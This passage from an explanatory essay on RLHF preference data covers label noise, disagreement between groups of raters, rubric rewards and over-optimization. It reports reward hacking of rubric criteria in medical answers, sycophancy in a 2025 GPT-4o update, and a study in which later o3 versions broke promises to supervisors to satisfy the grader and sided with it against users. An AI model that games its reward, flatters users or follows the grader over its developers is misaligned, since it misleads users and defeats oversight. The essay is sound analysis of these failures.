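If 1 percent of responses are relevant to each prompt, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, 100,000 allow 3.9 and a million allow 4.5. Each tenfold increase in data justifies raising the KL budget by about 2.3, or drawing about ten times as many responses in best-of-n.

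Label noise leaves this upper bound unchanged and lowers only the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee, by shrinking the constant in front of the square root. Their proof compares every pair within a small set of responses and ranks each response by its share of wins. With 5,000 comparisons, the set contains 100 responses, and each takes part in 99 comparisons, which lets many of the errors cancel out.

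The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy version, random errors changed 33.6 percent of the labels. The ceiling formula implies that two annotators this noisy would agree on only 55 to 66 percent of pairs, so these labels were noisier than most preference data. The best attainable gain still rose roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the noisy results about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve. Because all the labels came from one model's scores, the experiment shows only that more data can overcome noise, not pluralism.

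### A rising score is not evidence of improvement

Wu used the reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels for best-of-n sampling. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu selected the response that each reward model scored highest from samples of up to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels served as a proxy for true quality. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less selection improved quality. With half of them flipped, the selected responses were no better than random ones, yet the score used to select them kept rising with *n*.

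The score was bound to rise, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually greater than the highest of eight, even if all the numbers are random. A developer who watches only this score can't tell a useful reward model from a useless one. The test's measure of quality is also flawed, because it comes from a model trained on Anthropic's imperfect labels.

With half the labels flipped, the smaller type of reward model was useless, but its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. Optimizing against those scores would make answers longer, even though the labels contained no preference for length.

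Nash learning, which had the best worst-case guarantee in the previous section, needs a general preference model, which predicts the winner of each pair without scoring each response. Such a model can represent preferences that run in a cycle, but *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) argues that it may also be easier to exploit. If preferences do fit a single score, a scalar reward model can estimate a response's score from all of that response's comparisons, while an unrestricted preference model has to learn each pair separately.

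With the same number of labels, their upper limit on the largest error is about 1.9 times as high for the general model as for the scalar model when there are 10 responses, and about 6 times as high when there are 100. The argument, which they call heuristic, compares upper limits rather than actual errors and assumes there are no cycles. If cycles are common, a scalar model has errors that no amount of data can remove.

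### Two camps that want different things

Suppose half of users share Ana's tastes and half share Ben's. Each group's utility varies across responses with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two utilities is *c*. The average of the two has a standard deviation of √((1 + c) / 2).

If utilities follow bell curves, a KL budget of *K* raises whatever the developer optimizes by up to √(2K) of its own standard deviations. Optimizing for Ana's camp alone therefore gives that camp a gain of √(2K). Optimizing the average gives both camps the same gain, which is smaller by a factor of

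√((1 + c) / 2)

The same correlation determines how often people agree. If everyone chooses consistently, two people from the same camp always agree, and two people from different camps agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π. The table shows how often two people drawn at random from all users agree.

| Correlation between camps | Agreement | Share of the possible gain that each camp gets |
|---|---|---|
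| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 87% |
| 0 | 75% | 71% |
| −0.31 | 70% | 59% |
| −0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| −0.59 | 65% | 45% |
| −1 | 50% | 0% |

If two equal camps explained all the disagreement in preference data, then at 65 to 75 percent agreement, a shared assistant would give each camp only 45 to 71 percent of the gain it could get from a separate assistant. Optimizing harder raises both camps' gains but leaves this share unchanged. Optimizing for one camp alone gives the other *c* times as much, where *c* is the correlation between the camps' preferences. If *c* is −0.5 and the assistant is optimized for Ana's camp, Ben's camp loses half as much as Ana's gains.

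Noise can cause the same initial loss. Suppose everyone has the same standard, but random error in the score varies as much as true quality does. The developer then gets √(1/2), or 71 percent, of the possible gain. Averaging four independent rounds of labels raises this to 89 percent, and 16 rounds raise it to 97 percent. With two unrelated camps, the figure stays at 71 percent no matter how many labels the developer collects.

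Real populations have more than two camps, the camps differ in size, and their utilities may not follow bell curves. The percentages are therefore illustrations, but the difference between losses that more labels can fix and losses that they can't doesn't depend on those details.

### Noise: more labels, then more pressure

If repeat judgments show that most disagreement comes from within each person, the developer should buy more labels before raising the KL budget. New labels should correct more errors on pairs where preference models' predictions differ most. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset labelled by an AI system. The models' average prediction picked the right winner 92 percent of the time on the tenth of pairs where their predictions were closest, but only 59 percent of the time on the tenth where they differed most. Formenti and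 colleagues haven't yet shown that retraining on new labels for those pairs makes a preference model harder to exploit.

Better training methods can also help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a reward model that beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when 25 percent of labels were wrong.

The main drawback is diminishing returns. In the earlier example, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raised the limit on the gain by only about 14 percent. The developer also needs fresh human judgments of the assistant's answers at several levels of optimization pressure, because the reward model's score does not show when quality has peaked.

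### Pluralism: push on what people share, then personalize

People with opposite tastes in tone may all want correct facts and clear writing. A developer can optimize hard for these shared qualities and adjust the divisive ones for each user through settings or learned preferences.

*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) gives a formula for what personalization adds. Let *z* be the probability that a given user prefers the first of two options. The share of choices that a shared system satisfies is the average of *z* across users or one minus that average, whichever is larger. For a personalized system, take the larger of *z* and 1 − *z* for each user, then average across users. If half of users prefer the blunt reply 80 percent of the time and the other half prefer it 20 percent of the time, a shared system satisfies 50 percent of choices and a personalized one satisfies 80 percent.

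The paper concludes that personalization becomes more valuable as preferences become more diverse, but this holds only if users differ in which reply they usually prefer. If some users prefer the blunt reply 60 percent of the time and others prefer it 90 percent of the time, the blunt reply is best for everyone and personalization adds nothing.

The formula also assumes that the system knows each user's *z*, but past choices have so far improved predictions by only a few points. Dividing users into groups leaves less data for each group. Brodkey and colleagues point out that learning a separate policy for every combination of overlapping groups can create up to 2ᴳ learning problems for *G* groups, or 1,024 for ten.

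Training can also treat preference groups unequally by accident. A common reinforcement learning method compares each response's reward with the average for a batch of responses. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this is a problem because some preferences are easier to satisfy and so consistently earn higher rewards. Its method instead compares each reward with past rewards from the same preference group.

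When the developer can't tell which camp a user belongs to, optimizing less strongly for the qualities that divide users preserves more of the variety in the starting model's answers. Users can then ask for another answer or say what they want.

### Conflict between objectives: optimize under constraints

When objectives conflict, a weighted sum lets an assistant make up for a serious failure with easy successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much damage this can do. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. An AI judge checked each response against a rubric, or checklist of criteria, and the model was rewarded with the weighted sum of the criteria it met.

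The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, which measure whether the answer gets the decision right for that user. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers reduced the problem by putting related criteria into groups and giving credit for a group only if the response met all of them. Weaker optimization did not solve it. A stronger KL penalty restored the physicians' score only once the model had stopped learning, and shortening the answers by 42 percent made no difference.

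Suppose a group has three criteria and the model earns credit only if it meets all of them. If it meets each of the first two 90 percent of the time, independently, then meeting the third earns credit 81 percent of the time. If it meets each of the first two only 10 percent of the time, meeting the third earns credit 1 percent of the time. Meeting an easy criterion therefore earns little credit when the model usually fails the hard ones.

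Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also withholds credit for failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the physicians' score to 36.8 and the training-style score to 35.0. Both scores are higher than the weighted sum's, but the model still made worse decisions by the physicians' criteria than it had before training.

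OpenAI uses a similar principle for safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that gives an unsafe answer zero reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer little reward. An assistant can still earn a high reward on a dangerous request by offering a safe alternative. If the reward were an equally weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, a perfectly helpful but unsafe answer would earn as much as a perfectly safe but useless one.

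Another approach, Safe RLHF, collects separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, then maximizes a helpfulness score while keeping a harm score below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that this does not guarantee that the trained model will stay below the limit, and proposes a statistical test that would. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, but adds that weighted sums of conflicting objectives can also make training unstable.

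### Underspecification: add context or ask

The two-camp formula also applies when a prompt has two readings. If half of panicking users want comfort and half want a plan, and a reply's quality under one reading is unrelated to its quality under the other, training for the average gives each group 71 percent of the possible gain. In this case, though, the model can remove the loss by asking the user which one they want.

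Asking takes the user's time. Suppose the right kind of help is worth 1 to the user and the wrong kind is worth 0. If users split evenly, guessing is worth 0.5 on average, so asking is better whenever the user values the lost time at less than 0.5. If 90 percent want comfort, guessing comfort is worth 0.9, and asking is better only if the user values the lost time at less than 0.1. An assistant that always asks would therefore waste the time of users whose needs are easy to guess.

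Developers can also change the training prompts. *QUBRIC* (2026) rewrites them so that a judge can apply precise criteria to the answers. The rewritten prompts may no longer resemble what users type, and the assistant would then get little practice at noticing missing information. Adding context may also resolve only part of the disagreement, since the most direct experiment with human judges found that it removed just a tenth.

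### No stable preference: stop pushing

If repeat judgments show that people choose between two responses at random, a developer has no reason to make either one more likely. Optimizing for the chosen response in such pairs risks rewarding an irrelevant feature, such as length in Wu's test.

Constructed preferences are harder to handle because they may look consistent. Wu argues that averaging can remove random errors but not preferences shaped by wording, layout and context. Developers should therefore vary the order and wording before they collect more labels. If the preference then disappears, they should not change how the assistant behaves on such pairs.

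This policy could discard weak but real preferences, since Wu's experiments with flipped labels suggested that close pairs often contain useful information. A small margin is therefore not enough reason to drop a pair, and repeat judgments are a better test.

### When several explanations apply

Most datasets probably contain both noise and real disagreement between camps, which together reduce the gain further than either does alone. Suppose fully optimizing the camps' average would give each camp 71 percent of its possible gain, but noise limits the developer to 71 percent of the possible improvement in that average. Each camp then gets about 50 percent of its possible gain. More labels can raise this to 71 percent, but going higher requires personalization.

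Personalizing with too few labels can serve users worse than pooling everyone's labels. Suppose a developer has one round of labels from each of two camps, and the error in those labels has the same variance as the camp's utility. If the two camps' utilities correlate at 0.8, pooling the labels gives each camp 76 percent of the possible gain, while using each camp's labels separately gives 71 percent. If the utilities are uncorrelated, pooling gives only 50 percent, and separate labels still give 71 percent. A developer with few labels should therefore separate users only where their tastes differ sharply.

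Optimization pressure can also vary by type of request. Training can push an assistant strongly toward factual accuracy, set a hard limit on revealing private addresses, and barely influence whether it uses bullet points. A single KL penalty for all training does not distinguish between these cases.

### When people agree on the wrong thing

These policies treat disagreement as the warning sign, but people can also agree on a bad answer. The best-known case is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter users or endorse their beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses that match a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how such a bias passes from the labels to the reward model and then grows during training. This growth depends on whether the starting model's responses that endorse the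 user's view earn higher rewards, on average, than its other responses.

Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistaken belief 20 percent of the time, and 62 percent of annotators prefer the endorsement, which gives a reward margin of 0.5. Full training with a KL penalty of strength 1 raises the rate of endorsement to 29 percent. If the developer optimizes harder by lowering the penalty to 0.1, the rate rises to 97 percent. If 88 percent of annotators share the bias, the rate reaches 65 percent even with the penalty at 1. Higher agreement makes the outcome worse because the reward model learns a stronger preference for endorsement.

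Something similar may have happened to ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

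Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, gave more weight to the users' reaction, and released the update. The case shows that users can approve of a change that the developer later judges harmful, but not how much damage the ratings did by themselves, because several changes went out together.

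In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed the limits of serving 500 million weekly users with one personality, writing that "a single default can't capture every preference." Personalization could address that problem, but it would not have protected users who enjoyed being flattered.

Optimization can also teach a model to aim at the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other stated that the grader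 rewarded honesty and that leadership wanted the task finished.

In the next test, the models could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents stated that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent of the time when they stated that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied by test.

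The versions come from one training run, so the study can't separate the effect of optimization pressure from the effects of everything else that changed during training. Still, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developer's intentions whenever the two agree. Neither cleaner labels nor an ordinary accuracy test would therefore reveal the difference.

### How far rubrics and verifiable rewards have replaced preference scores

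Developers now train models to reason mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls this the method of choice for mathematics, coding and similar tasks, and describes how rubrics have extended it to fields such as medicine and law. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that rubrics and verifiable rewards complement each other, and cites work in which combining them did better than using either alone.

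Rubrics make the criteria visible, but an AI judge still has to apply them. Plesner and colleagues trained small models with a range of judges and compared the judges' verdicts with those of three leading models. On difficult medical questions, two judges had almost the same agreement with the leading models, about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with Gemma 4 26B gave some of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B made the model worse. Agreement is no better a guide to the results of optimization with AI judges than with human ones.

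Rubrics do not end over-optimization either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that models trained on them learned to exploit the criteria, and proposed randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. The damage varies by field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66 and 94 percent of comparisons, but almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing.

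Pairwise comparisons remain useful where nobody can check the answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models on pairwise comparisons without any human preference labels. On a medical benchmark, this worked better than rubrics written for each question, and people preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a mixture of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its Model Spec and whether users like the answer. Preference scores are only one part of such a mixture, but they still influence the qualities on which people disagree most, such as tone, length and format.
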